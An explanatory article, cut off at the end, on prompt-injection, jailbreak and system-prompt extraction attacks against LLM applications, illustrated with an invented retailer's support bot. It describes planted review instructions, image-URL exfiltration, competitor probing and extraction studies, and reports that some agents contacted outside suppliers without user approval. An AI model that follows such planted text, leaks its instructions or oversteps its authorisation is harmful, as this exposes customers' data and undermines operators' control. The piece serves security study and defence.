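# Prompt-based attacks on LLM applications: data leakage, competitive intelligence extraction and misuse, and how they differ from classic software attacks

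## How a chatbot application is built and who can attack it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. An LLM application is any product that sends text to a model and uses the reply, such as a customer-service bot, search tool or office assistant. Its operator is the company that builds or deploys it, which is usually not the developer that trained the model. A prompt-based attack arrives as ordinary input, such as a typed question, an email or a paragraph on a web page. The attacker needs only a way to get text to the model, not a bug in the application's conventional code.

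*An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) traces the first report of prompt injection to May 2022, when researchers at Preamble, an AI safety company, found the weakness in OpenAI's GPT-3 and told OpenAI privately. The paper adds that accounts of the discovery differ. Riley Goodside made the attack widely known in September 2022 by posting a demonstration on Twitter. Its name alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Many early demonstrations aimed to produce comical or offensive answers. Applications now look up records and move money, so the same trick can do much more harm.

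### One message, step by step

An invented homeware retailer has a support assistant on its website. The retailer rents a model from a developer and has written its own code around it. That code gives the assistant two tools, which are functions that the application can run when the model outputs a request for them. The order-lookup tool takes an order number and returns the customer's name, address, purchases and delivery status. The refund tool sends money back to the customer's card, with staff approval required above $100. The application also has a document store, which holds the returns policy, product manuals, suppliers' product sheets, customer reviews and a folder of staff notes on past complaints. Under an unpublished discount rule, a customer who threatens to cancel an order may have 15% off once.

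A customer types that her $40 lamp arrived with a cracked base, gives the order number and asks for her money back. The application then goes through roughly these steps (the order of the first four varies between products):

1. The retailer's code starts to fill the context window, which is all the text the model has before it when it produces an answer. First comes the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Here it tells the model to be polite, to stick to the retailer's business, and when to offer the 15%.
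2. The code adds the tool descriptions: each tool's name, what it does and what information it needs.
3. The code searches the document store for passages close in meaning to the customer's message and adds the best matches. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It usually works by turning each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near one another. For the cracked lamp the search brings back the policy on breakages, the supplier's product sheet and two customer reviews.
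4. The customer's message goes in, after any earlier turns of the conversation.
5. The model produces output. This time the output is a request, in a fixed format, to run the order lookup. The model has no connection to the order database. The retailer's code picks out the request, runs the query under the application's own credentials and adds the result to the context window.
6. The model runs again on the longer text and requests a refund of $40. The code pays it. A third run produces a reply to the customer.
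7. The code displays the reply in the customer's browser. If it turns web addresses in the reply into live links and images, the browser will fetch the images without anyone clicking.

In this sequence, the model only produces text, and the code around it determines what actions that text triggers. The loop in steps 5 and 6 also makes the assistant a simple agent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term for software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on the output and feeds the results back in.

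Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of the attacks on deployed models to four common practices, all of which the lamp query involves. Operators put their instructions in the same context window as the user's text, pull in outside documents at run time, use the model's output to fill web pages or build commands, and let agents act on that output. The underlying problem is that the model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a review reaches it in the same form as a sentence in the system prompt.

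The customer sees only her own message and the final reply. The rest of this text is hidden context: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the retrieved passages, the raw lookup result and, in some products, a memory of earlier conversations. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes a list of the most critical risks to LLM applications (OWASP, 2026), now treats the exposure of hidden context as a separate risk, according to an SC Media article produced in partnership with the project.

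### Who can get text into the window

Attackers differ in which of these steps they can write to. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish query access, the ability to send messages to a model, from resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will later take in. They also describe control over a model's training data and over the model itself, but visiting the retailer's website gives an attacker neither. The retailer therefore has three people to worry about.

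An ordinary user has query access and enters at step 4. They can reach everything in the context window of their own conversation and can use the tools to do anything the retailer's code allows. If the lookup tool accepts any order number, a user who types a stranger's number may get the stranger's address, unless the code first checks that the order belongs to the logged-in account. The wording of a prompt can't change the result of that check. Most of these attackers probably have mundane aims, such as getting a larger refund than the policy allows.

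A competitor posing as a user has the same access as a real one. The retailer cannot tell the two apart from any single message, and the competitor may never send a suspicious one. The competitor differs in its aim and in its patience to spread hundreds of questions over many sessions. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) describes how an attacker can map an assistant by asking what it can do, whether it has a knowledge base, which tools and user roles exist, and what it will refuse. Each question looks harmless, but together the answers show how the application is set up. Meiri's group at Akamai saw this pattern in research on more than 170 real assistants, some of which resisted direct requests for sensitive information but still revealed their tools and limits. Akamai sells a filter for such applications and was about to add a detector for this sort of probing, so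 its claims of urgency call for some caution, though the mechanism itself is plausible. A competitor of the retailer could learn the returns policy's unwritten exceptions, the list of tools and quite possibly the discount rule, and could save the answers to train a rival bot, a practice known as distillation.

The third attacker has resource control and never opens the chat window. At the retailer, this could be anyone who can post a product review or supply a product sheet. The text they plant stays in the document store until step 3 pulls it into someone else's conversation. It can then affect anything that conversation has access to, including the customer's order details and the refund tool. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in many such cases the person harmed is the application's own user. Because the reply goes to the customer, the attacker needs a separate channel to get data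 out. Researchers have demonstrated one that uses an image address on the attacker's server with the private data written into it. When the browser fetches the image at step 7, it sends the data to that server. This is an example of exfiltration, which means moving data to a place the attacker can read. Without such a channel, the planted text can still change what the customer is told or which tool runs.

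### Injection and jailbreak

Three terms recur in the literature on these attacks, and writers often blur them.

- **Direct prompt injection**: the user types text meant to override the operator's instructions.
- **Indirect prompt injection**: somebody plants instructions in a document, email or web page that the model later takes in.
- **Jailbreak**: an input gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse.

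The two kinds of injection differ in how the text reaches the model, while "jailbreak" refers to which restriction the text bypasses. A single input can therefore be an injection, a jailbreak, or both, as some borderline cases on the retailer's assistant show.

A user who tells the assistant to ignore its rule about sticking to the retailer's business and write a school essay is using direct injection. This isn't a jailbreak, because the developer never trained the model to refuse essays. Someone who hides a request for a dangerous recipe in a bedtime story is attempting a jailbreak, but if they are using the model without an operator's instructions, it isn't injection because there are no such instructions to override.

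Suppose next that a customer posts a review containing instructions, then opens the chat and asks about the product. The attacker and the user are the same person, but this counts as indirect injection because the instructions came in through the document store. A filter that inspects only the customer's typed message would miss them. A harder case to classify is a customer who pastes in an email without knowing that it contains hidden instructions. Going by who planted the instructions, this is also indirect, even though they arrive in the user's message. The NIST glossary doesn't fully settle the question, because it defines indirect injection by resource control "rather than through user-provided input", and here the attacker controls the email but the user provides it.

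A planted review might also contain a role-play that gets the assistant to produce content the developer trained it to refuse. By the definitions above, this is both an indirect injection and a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues define every jailbreak as a direct attack by the main user in their glossary, but list jailbreaking among the techniques in their chapter on indirect injection. They also use the term more broadly, to cover defeating restrictions set by an operator's system prompt as well as those set by training, so even the school essay might qualify. The narrower sense seems more useful because the developer's trained refusals and the operator's written rules differ so much in who can repair them.

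### Four things an attacker may want

Neither the route nor the technique says what the attacker is after. Four goals cover most of it.

In **information extraction**, the attacker tries to obtain hidden context, private data or the model's training data. For example, a user of the retailer's assistant indirectly asks it to repeat the text that preceded the conversation, and gets the system prompt, including the discount rule.

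**Competitive intelligence extraction** means questioning a rival's application to learn how it works or to copy it. A competing shop runs dozens of conversations with small variations (a complaint, a mention of a lower price elsewhere, a threat to cancel) and notes which ones produce an offer. It too learns the discount rule, even though the assistant never disclosed any of its instructions.

**Behaviour misuse** means getting the application to perform tasks, make promises or take actions that its operator did not intend. For example, a user persuades a retailer's assistant to refund a lamp that arrived in perfect condition. Getting the assistant to write a school essay is also misuse, because the retailer pays for every word the model produces.

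**Content abuse** means getting the application to produce harmful, illegal or embarrassing material. For example, someone might get the assistant to write a slur, then post a screenshot that shows the retailer's logo.

One attack can serve several of these. Suppose a rival lamp maker posts a review that instructs the assistant to tell anyone who asks about this lamp that its manufacturer covers up house fires, and to end the reply with an image whose URL contains the customer's order details. When the customer with the cracked base writes in, the reply defames a supplier under the retailer's name, which is content abuse. It also sends her address to a stranger, which is information extraction. The support assistant is now steering buyers away from the shop's own stock, which is behaviour misuse.

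Achieving one goal can also lead to another. A competitor who extracts the discount rule has met the first two goals at once. If someone then posts the rule on a bargain-hunters' forum, any reader can get 15% off by threatening to cancel. This requires no injection, because the assistant is following its instructions.

### The OWASP and NIST categories

Attempts to classify these attacks go back to at least 2023, and the early ones are now useful mainly for explaining why older papers use the same terms differently. In 2024 Rossi and colleagues adopted the division into direct and indirect injection from research published the year before. They collected seventeen variations from papers, forums and social media, and grouped them into six direct and four indirect classes. They counted jailbreaks as direct injections and treated prompt leaking, the extraction of hidden instructions, as one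 possible aim. Later that year Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, objected that people were using "injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and proposed jailbreaking, injection and leaking as three types with separate objectives. They also noted that if the prompt behind a nutrition company's chatbot leaked, a competitor could offer the same service without paying for the research. But they describe the objective of injection as altering the model's output, which does not cover misuse of the refund tool.

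Two classification schemes are in wide use. The August 2026 edition of the OWASP list ranks ten entries, largely by a vote among practitioners. The 2025 NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker violates: availability, integrity, privacy, or the owner's restrictions on use. NIST calls this last kind of violation misuse. OWASP provides its own mapping between its entries and NIST's work. The table below instead starts from the four goals, and its matches are an unofficial reading of the published definitions.

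| Attacker's goal | OWASP 2026 | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure; LLM08 Hidden context exposure; LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses, if the leak comes through the document search | Privacy compromise (NISTAML.03), including prompt extraction and data extraction |
| Competitive intelligence extraction | No entry of its own. Parts of LLM02, LLM08 and LLM06 Unbounded consumption (model cloning) | No category of its own. Privacy compromise, through prompt extraction or model extraction |
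| Behaviour misuse | LLM03 Excessive agency; LLM06 for running up costs; LLM07 Misinformation for false promises | Integrity violation (NISTAML.02); availability violation (NISTAML.01) if other users lose service; misuse (NISTAML.04) for off-limits tasks |
| Content abuse | No entry of its own. Appears as an effect of LLM01 Prompt injection | Misuse (NISTAML.04); integrity violation if a third party planted the text |

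Since June 2025, the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so anyone using the NIST identifiers for formal reporting should check them against the current copy.

Prompt injection has no row because it is a method that can serve any of the goals. NIST's index reflects this by listing direct injection under all four violated properties. The OWASP list ranks injection first, alongside entries that name a consequence (disclosure) or a design fault (excessive agency). An improper refund therefore appears there twice, under LLM01 for the text that caused it and under LLM03 for the tool that was too freely available. NIST treats it as a single integrity violation carried out through query access. The double entry arguably helps engineers, because each entry points to a different repair, but it makes the list a poor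 basis for counting attacks. LLM10, Improper output handling, also concerns a fault in the surrounding code. According to Invicti, a security vendor, the 2026 edition explicitly extends it to software that fetches links automatically, which is the weakness at step 7.

The schemes also differ on whether an attack requires an attacker. NIST's taxonomy covers only adversaries, but OWASP's definition of prompt injection, as worded in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, also includes input from a legitimate user if it alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Under OWASP's definition, a customer who innocently writes "forget what I said before, start again" has committed a prompt injection if the message makes the assistant stop following its instructions.

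NIST's scheme has a category that fits content abuse, called misuse, and OWASP's does not. But NIST's index lists indirect injection under availability, integrity and privacy, not under misuse. So under NIST's scheme, a slur from the assistant is a misuse violation if a user prompted it and an integrity violation if a planted review triggered it.

Neither scheme properly covers the competitor. Vassilev and colleagues define model extraction as an attack that targets a model's architecture and parameters. Their index lists it only for predictive AI (classifiers and the like), although the text also discusses it for language models. OWASP mentions model cloning under unbounded consumption, where the remedy is a cap on requests. A rival who works out the discount rule from a few dozen conversations steals no parameters and stays under any reasonable cap. The closest fit is LLM08, which Meiri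 reads as covering the disclosure of an application's behavioural logic and workflow rules, even if none of the original wording leaks.

Vassilev and colleagues write that operators' prompts can count as commercial secrets, and they discuss extracting them as theft. OWASP instead advises operators, according to SC Media's summary, to assume that outsiders may discover anything in the hidden context, to keep credentials and other secrets out of it, and never to rely on it as the only control over who may do what. Under that advice, the retailer should remove the discount rule from the system prompt and enforce the $100 limit in the code behind the refund tool.

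## Why a model can follow an attacker's text, and how that differs from SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, but the comparison is only partly right. In both attacks, a program combines its owner's instructions with an attacker's text and passes them on as one string. Database programmers have a fix that works for every possible input, but nobody has found an equivalent for language models.

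### The attack on a database

Suppose the retailer's website also has an ordinary order-tracking page, with no language model behind it. A customer logs in and types an order number. The page's code then builds a query in SQL, the language in which programs send commands to a database, by joining strings:

```
"SELECT item, address FROM orders
 WHERE customer_id = 4471 AND order_number = '" + typed_text + "'"
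```

The 4471 comes from her login. If she types 20318, the database looks for order 20318 belonging to customer 4471. The quotation marks show the database's parser, the component that works out the structure of a command, where the typed value starts and stops. An attacker can therefore type a quotation mark too:

```
' OR '1'='1
```

After joining, the database receives this:

```
SELECT item, address FROM orders
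WHERE customer_id = 4471 AND order_number = '' OR '1'='1'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so a row now qualifies if it belongs to customer 4471 and has an empty order number, or if 1 equals 1, which is always true. The page therefore lists every customer's address. The database correctly ran the command it received. The attacker's first quotation mark closed the value early, so the rest of the typed text became part of the command.

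The standard repair is a parameterised query, which has placeholders where the values will go:

```
SELECT item, address FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = ? AND order_number = ?
```

The parser turns this template into a fixed structure of two comparisons joined by AND, and the database fills in the values separately. If someone types the same attack, the database searches for an order whose number is that exact string and finds none.

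This holds for every input because no step parses the value, so the programmer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type. But a placeholder can only stand for a value, so code that lets users choose a table name needs some other protection. Parameterised queries also don't restrict which records a user can see. If the programmer forgets the condition on `customer_id`, anyone who enters another customer's order number gets that customer's address without injecting anything.

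### The same steps with a prompt

The retailer's assistant also starts by joining strings, which its code places in the context window. A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts each token into a vector and uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

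Inside the model, a mechanism called attention sets how much each token affects the processing of the others. For the tokens at positions *i* and *j*, the standard score is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the model computes from its current representations of the two tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. A higher score lets more information flow from *j* to *i*. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, point out that nothing in this formula records where either token came from.

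A database parser determines which characters belong to the command before anything runs. A standard LLM has no such step, so whether a sentence in a review acts as an instruction depends on how the trained network responds to it in that context. Developers train these networks to follow instructions in text.

A true equivalent of the parameterised query would put the review in a separate slot, whose contents the model could use but never follow as instructions. This is hard to build because the model has to process the review's meaning to answer a question about the lamp, and that meaning includes anything the reviewer asks for. A database doesn't have this problem because it can compare one order number with others without interpreting what the characters mean.

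### Role markers and ranked instructions

Developers label the parts of a prompt with role markers, special tokens indicating that the text after them comes from the operator, the user or a tool. The application can keep outsiders from entering genuine markers. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models against injection, assumes this protection but warns that attackers can still write imitation markers or fake replies that have a similar effect.

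Even a genuine role marker is a token whose effect the model learned from examples. In ordinary training conversations, the user's marker always precedes text that reads like a user's, so the model can learn to identify the role from the style instead. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) separated the effects of marker and style by wrapping identical web text in five different role markers and training simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the role from the model's internal activity. When marker and style conflicted, style had more influence than the marker on the role the probes detected.

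Labels can also be wrong before the model receives them. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which the surrounding software moves outside content to a more privileged position. If the retailer's code summarised each day's reviews and stored the summary in the system prompt, an instruction planted in a review could reach the model labelled as the operator's, and even a model that ranked labels perfectly would then follow it.

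The model learns this ranking through further training on an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator outranks the user and the user outranks retrieved text. Developers write conversations where a low-ranking passage contradicts a high-ranking one, then adjust the network to make it more likely to follow the higher-ranking one. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) dates the first such training to 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was trained on three levels. The paper's method uses five levels and requires a wider gap in probability between the good and bad answers when the conflicting texts are further apart in rank.

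Such training makes many attacks fail, but it can't provide the guarantee that the parser does. Developers can test thousands of conflicting instructions, but the next conflict, perhaps in another language or disguised as a forwarded memo, will still be a new input, and nobody has proved how the model will handle it. StruQ imitates parameterised queries with reserved markers, but *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that it, too, works only as far as the model adheres to them.

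### The NCSC's "inherently confusable deputy"

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, made this difference the basis of a warning to security professionals on 8 December 2025. He is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and he had noticed that many people with experience in web security assumed the two flaws were alike. His argument runs as follows:

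1. In a database, instructions are things the engine does, and data is what it stores or uses in a query. The two also differ in how a computer processes them in other classic attacks, such as buffer overflows. The lasting repairs for all these flaws enforce that difference.
2. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because all it does is predict the next token.
3. Attack detection, training on ranked instructions and marking out the data all lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it. It is therefore "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that SQL injection allows.
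4. Designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and concentrate on making attacks rarer and less damaging. Where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve an interview. The candidate has no power to approve interviews, but the recruiter's system does, and the candidate uses the hidden text to exploit that power.

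Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who it is acting for and apply that person's permissions. In the CV case, the model has already mixed the recruiter's request with the candidate's text by the time it outputs a score, and there is no reliable record of which one the score reflects. This is why David C calls the model inherently confusable.

This seems right as advice for anyone deploying today's models, but step 2 is a weak point if the argument is about what is possible. Predicting the next token doesn't in itself prevent a system from separating instructions from data. A network could make the same prediction from tokens that each carry an unforgeable label of origin, but standard models don't receive such labels.

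Models also develop some internal separation without them. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared a small Llama model's internal representations of leaked system prompts with those of ordinary user messages. The measured distance between the two groups rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. Some of this distance may reflect style, because system prompts and users' questions read differently whatever their source. Still, the model carries information relevant to the distinction, though unreliably.

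David C also says at first that complete mitigation may never come, but later writes of inherently confusable models that "the risk can't be mitigated". The evidence for the stronger claim has to come from attempts to build the missing separation, and from proofs that such attempts must fail.

### Building the separation into the model

Several research teams have changed the model so that every token is marked by where it came from. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this at the input. A token in an instruction keeps its usual vector, but if the same token appears in data, the method rotates its vector by 90 degrees, turning each pair of entries (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). Whatever a reviewer types, the word "refund" in a review therefore enters the network as a different vector from "refund" in the system prompt. The team then fine-tuned the altered models on about 52,000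 ordinary tasks, none of them attacks, so that the models could learn to use the new vectors.

To measure the separation, the researchers placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the instruction part but not in the data part. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than for versions that had only markers and a written explanation. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of indirect injection, but only from 45% to 36% on another. When the researchers gave the injected words instruction vectors instead, the model followed them almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation caused the improvement.

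A label at the input may fade as it passes through dozens of layers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) therefore adds a trained privilege signal at the model's intermediate layers. The paper reports attack success rates 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than with earlier methods when attackers use the model's gradients to search for effective wording.

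Zhang and colleagues go further and change the attention formula. They assign every token to one of four "rings": operator, the model's own output, user, or untrusted source. A learned number for each pair of rings then enters the score:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i,r_j}$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two tokens' rings. Training starts with a strongly negative *B* wherever the user's or the model's own tokens would attend to untrusted ones, which nearly cuts off the flow of information from the untrusted tokens. The paper reports near-zero attack success on four test sets where the undefended model followed 17% to 33% of injections. These sets can't be very demanding, though, since DataSentinel, an existing detector, missed at most 2.3% of the attacks on any of them.

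A larger problem is how Zhang and colleagues built their training data and held-out test set. They insert an injected instruction into a harmless document and label only that passage untrusted, leaving the rest of the document trusted. A retailer can't do this because it doesn't know which sentence of a review is the attack. It would have to label the whole review untrusted, and then the near-cutoff of attention might also keep the assistant from using the review's honest remarks about the lamp.

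Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) address that difficulty in *Heads of Security*. A model has many attention units, called heads, which specialise in different functions. Their method gives each head a small set of learned gates, which multiply its attention to untrusted tokens by a factor between 0 and 1. The gates can largely block untrusted text from heads involved in following instructions while letting other heads process it.

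They tested the gates against an attacking model that had learned, by trial and reward, to rewrite injections until they worked. The strongest such attacker succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had already trained on ranked instructions. The gates reduced that rate to 10%, and reduced the rate on the larger Llama-3.3-70B from 99% to 1%. An attacker with full access to the internals of the gated GPT-OSS model could still succeed 50% of the time, using roughly three times as much computation.

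The gates also had side effects. The Llama model completed 18% of one set of agent tasks with the gates, down from 34% without them. When asked to report suspicious emails, the GPT-OSS model flagged 3% of injections with the gates and 11% without them. Shilov and colleagues also tried ASIDE on GPT-OSS-20B. The model stopped producing usable tool calls and completed 10% of tasks on a standard agent benchmark. Three people worked on both papers, so the test probably wasn't biased against ASIDE.

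These designs bring models closer to the protection that databases have, but don't match it. An attacker can't forge the label, which is an improvement on markers made of text, but the network's response to the label still comes from training. In a parameterised query, the database keeps the value separate and can't execute it.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Three papers from 2026 offer proofs that no complete fix can exist, each for a different kind of system. A proof is needed because the lack of a complete fix so far doesn't show that one is impossible.

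Pant and colleagues, three independent researchers, consider models that process trusted and untrusted text together, with no unforgeable barrier between the two. These models base their security decisions (whether to refuse, run a tool or write to memory) on that shared processing. The researchers require a model to make the same security decisions for any two outside texts that mean the same thing, so rewording an attack or adding a meaningless string to it should not change those decisions.

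Their proof begins with the difficulty of telling where a representation came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guesser has an error rate of

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the guesser is still wrong 5% of the time. Untrusted text also affects the computation behind the security decisions, or the model couldn't answer questions about it. Finally, training covers a finite number of wordings, while any one meaning has endlessly many. Pant and colleagues conclude that no amount of training can guarantee the required consistency.

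That much is reasonable, but the last step of the proof concludes that the property fails because nothing guarantees it, which doesn't follow. A model that refused every tool request would satisfy the requirement, because it would treat all wordings alike. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, however the attacker phrased it, would also satisfy it, so consistency doesn't make a model resistant to injection. The theorem also doesn't cover models with hard barriers inside them or applications where separate code decides which tools may run. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an example of the separation they call for, but ASIDE's own results include many successful attacks, so a design outside the theorem's scope can still be vulnerable.

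*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that no wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it, can have all three of these properties: similar prompts get similar rewrites (continuity), safe prompts pass through unchanged, and every rewritten prompt falls below a chosen danger threshold. The proof rests on a series of safe prompts that approach the threshold. Each passes through unchanged, so by continuity the prompt at the limit does too, and that prompt is on the threshold, not below it.

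A prompt exactly on the threshold may do no harm, and Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions about how steeply danger rises to show that clearly unsafe prompts get through. The argument also requires a space of prompts without gaps, but text is made of discrete tokens. For finite sets, they prove only that a wrapper which makes every prompt safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. That is little loss for a filter that replaces every attack with a single refusal. A computer has checked the proofs, but this can't show that real filters meet the assumptions. The paper leaves open the use of training, changes to the model, filters that block prompts outright, and human review.

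*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) presents an argument that applies however the model works. It considers two situations that look identical to an agent, one where an action is appropriate and one where an attacker has faked the same evidence. Whatever rule the agent follows, it must act with the same probability *p* in both. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing one error increases the other. A human clerk with the same information would do no better. The theorem assumes that such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that it doesn't prove this. A signature check or a call to the customer may tell the two apart.

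These results don't rule out a secure application built around an insecure model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked guarantee for a design in which an agent that reads untrusted text permanently loses the tools an injection could misuse. The guarantee excludes several cases, including tools whose reply depends on the call.

### When nobody injects an instruction

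Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's indistinguishable situations point to false claims as a second cause of failure. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email contains no command to ignore anything, and the right response depends on whether the statement is true. The retailer faces the same problem whenever a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. Even perfect separation of instructions from data would let a false claim through, because the claim is the sort of data the assistant needs.

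In one of their experiments, an attacking model wrote emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for summaries. The emails were meant to make the assistant send a reply that the user hadn't authorised. With up to 45 attempts per case, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 cases, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails. It most often forged an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. Such a forgery is arguably still an injected instruction, though a better disguised one.

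Other failures in the same study involved no deception, and occurred because the models applied a real permission too widely. An assistant received an email thread with two requests, one that its user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and one that the user hadn't, such as confirming a commitment to an outside supplier. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. An explicit rule that outside messages needed approval cut this to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

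The user's own message raises the same difficulty for a customer-facing assistant, because it is supposed to steer the model. Zhang and colleagues accordingly place it in a permitted ring, and Zverev and colleagues limit their method to products where the roles are clear in advance, such as an email client that always treats incoming mail as data. Labels of origin therefore help the retailer against planted reviews but do little against a dishonest customer or a competitor, because both write to the assistant as ordinary users.

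The order-tracking query with the forgotten `customer_id` is a closer parallel here than the one with the stray quotation mark. The programmer can fix that query by adding the missing condition, and the same check in the code behind the assistant's lookup tool will protect other customers' orders. The 15% discount is harder to protect because the retailer wants the assistant to offer it. A competitor can piece the rule together from dozens of conversations in which the assistant answered every question properly.

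## Extracting the hidden instructions

The 15% discount rule is written in the assistant's system prompt, so a competitor could learn it from a single reply that repeated the prompt, rather than piecing it together from dozens of conversations.

A system prompt usually covers the assistant's role, the jobs it accepts, the exceptions it may make and the requests it should refuse. At the retailer, a stranger could also learn from the tool descriptions that a refund tool exists and what information it requires. If the descriptions include the rule that staff approve refunds above $100, a fraudster could claim $99 to avoid that check.

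The model can disclose all this because the text is in its context window, and it can copy or paraphrase anything there. The assistant needs that ability to quote the returns policy to a customer. The operator can add an instruction to keep the others confidential, but it works only as far as the model follows it.

Some developers also leave passwords and access keys in this text. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* points out that a key written into a tool description also reaches the model, and that this triggers no error or log entry. Auth0 sells access-control software, but a key can reach the model this way whether or not a developer uses its products.

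### Four ways to get the text

The simplest method is to ask for them. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) began by asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to show its system prompt so that they could compare it with those of its subagents, the helper models it hands work to. Claude Code complied at once. The subagents refused the same request, but revealed their prompts after the researchers told Claude Code to try a more persuasive approach with them. The five prompts totalled 6,973 tokens.

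Attackers can also ask for the text in a different format. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) kept only system prompts that their test models protected against a direct request, then asked for the same text in various encodings. When they asked for YAML, a format for configuration files, leak rates ranged from 50% to 96% across seven models. With Morse code, the rate never exceeded 20%. Disguising the request or the answer doesn't seem to explain the leaks, since Morse code disguises text more than YAML does. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the models treat the request as a harmless conversion task, and a system prompt does resemble a configuration file. They counted a fragment or a paraphrase as a full leak, so their rates may overstate how often a model revealed the whole prompt.

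An attacker can also try to persuade the assistant over several turns. They might ask which topics it covers, then what it has to decline, then how it decides, building on each answer. Some attackers claim to be auditors. Others state a false version of the instructions and wait for the assistant to correct it, or begin with an unrelated task.

In reconstruction, the attacker collects the application's answers to harmless questions and has a second model infer what instructions would produce them. A secrecy rule is little help because the attacker never requests anything secret, but the reconstructed instructions tend to lose detail. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such method, output2prompt, recovered an average of 0.3% of the distinctive terms when tested on 150 system prompts.

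### JustAsk and its 41 models

Zheng and colleagues built an attacker, JustAsk, that chooses among these approaches by itself. It is a coding agent with a fixed menu of 28 techniques, 14 of them single messages and 14 longer conversations. For each target it picks the technique *s* with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

where $\bar{r}_s$ is the technique's success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it and *N* is the total number of attempts. The second term is large for techniques it has rarely used, so the agent keeps exploring instead of repeating its first success.

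The targets were 41 commercial models, which the researchers reached in January 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. JustAsk had 20 attempts at each. The researchers had no original text to check most of the results against, so they measured whether the answers agreed with one another. They turned each answer into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of pairs:

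$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{e_A \cdot e_B}{\lVert e_A\rVert\,\lVert e_B\rVert}$$

The consistency score is the average of two of these similarities, one between answers to the same technique used twice and one between answers to different techniques. A score of at least 0.7 counted as a successful extraction.

JustAsk succeeded on all 41 models by that standard. It needed an average of 4.8 turns for the 12 closed models, 2.4 for the 23 models with downloadable weights, and 1.3 for the 6 community fine-tunes (models that hobbyists or small companies have adapted). One request to reflect on their own guidelines was enough for 33 of the 41.

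Zheng and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.7 after looking at how the scores of successful and failed attempts were distributed. The reported success rate depends heavily on that choice, falling from 90% at a cutoff of 0.75 to 73% at 0.80 and 46% at 0.85.

### Answers that agree and are wrong

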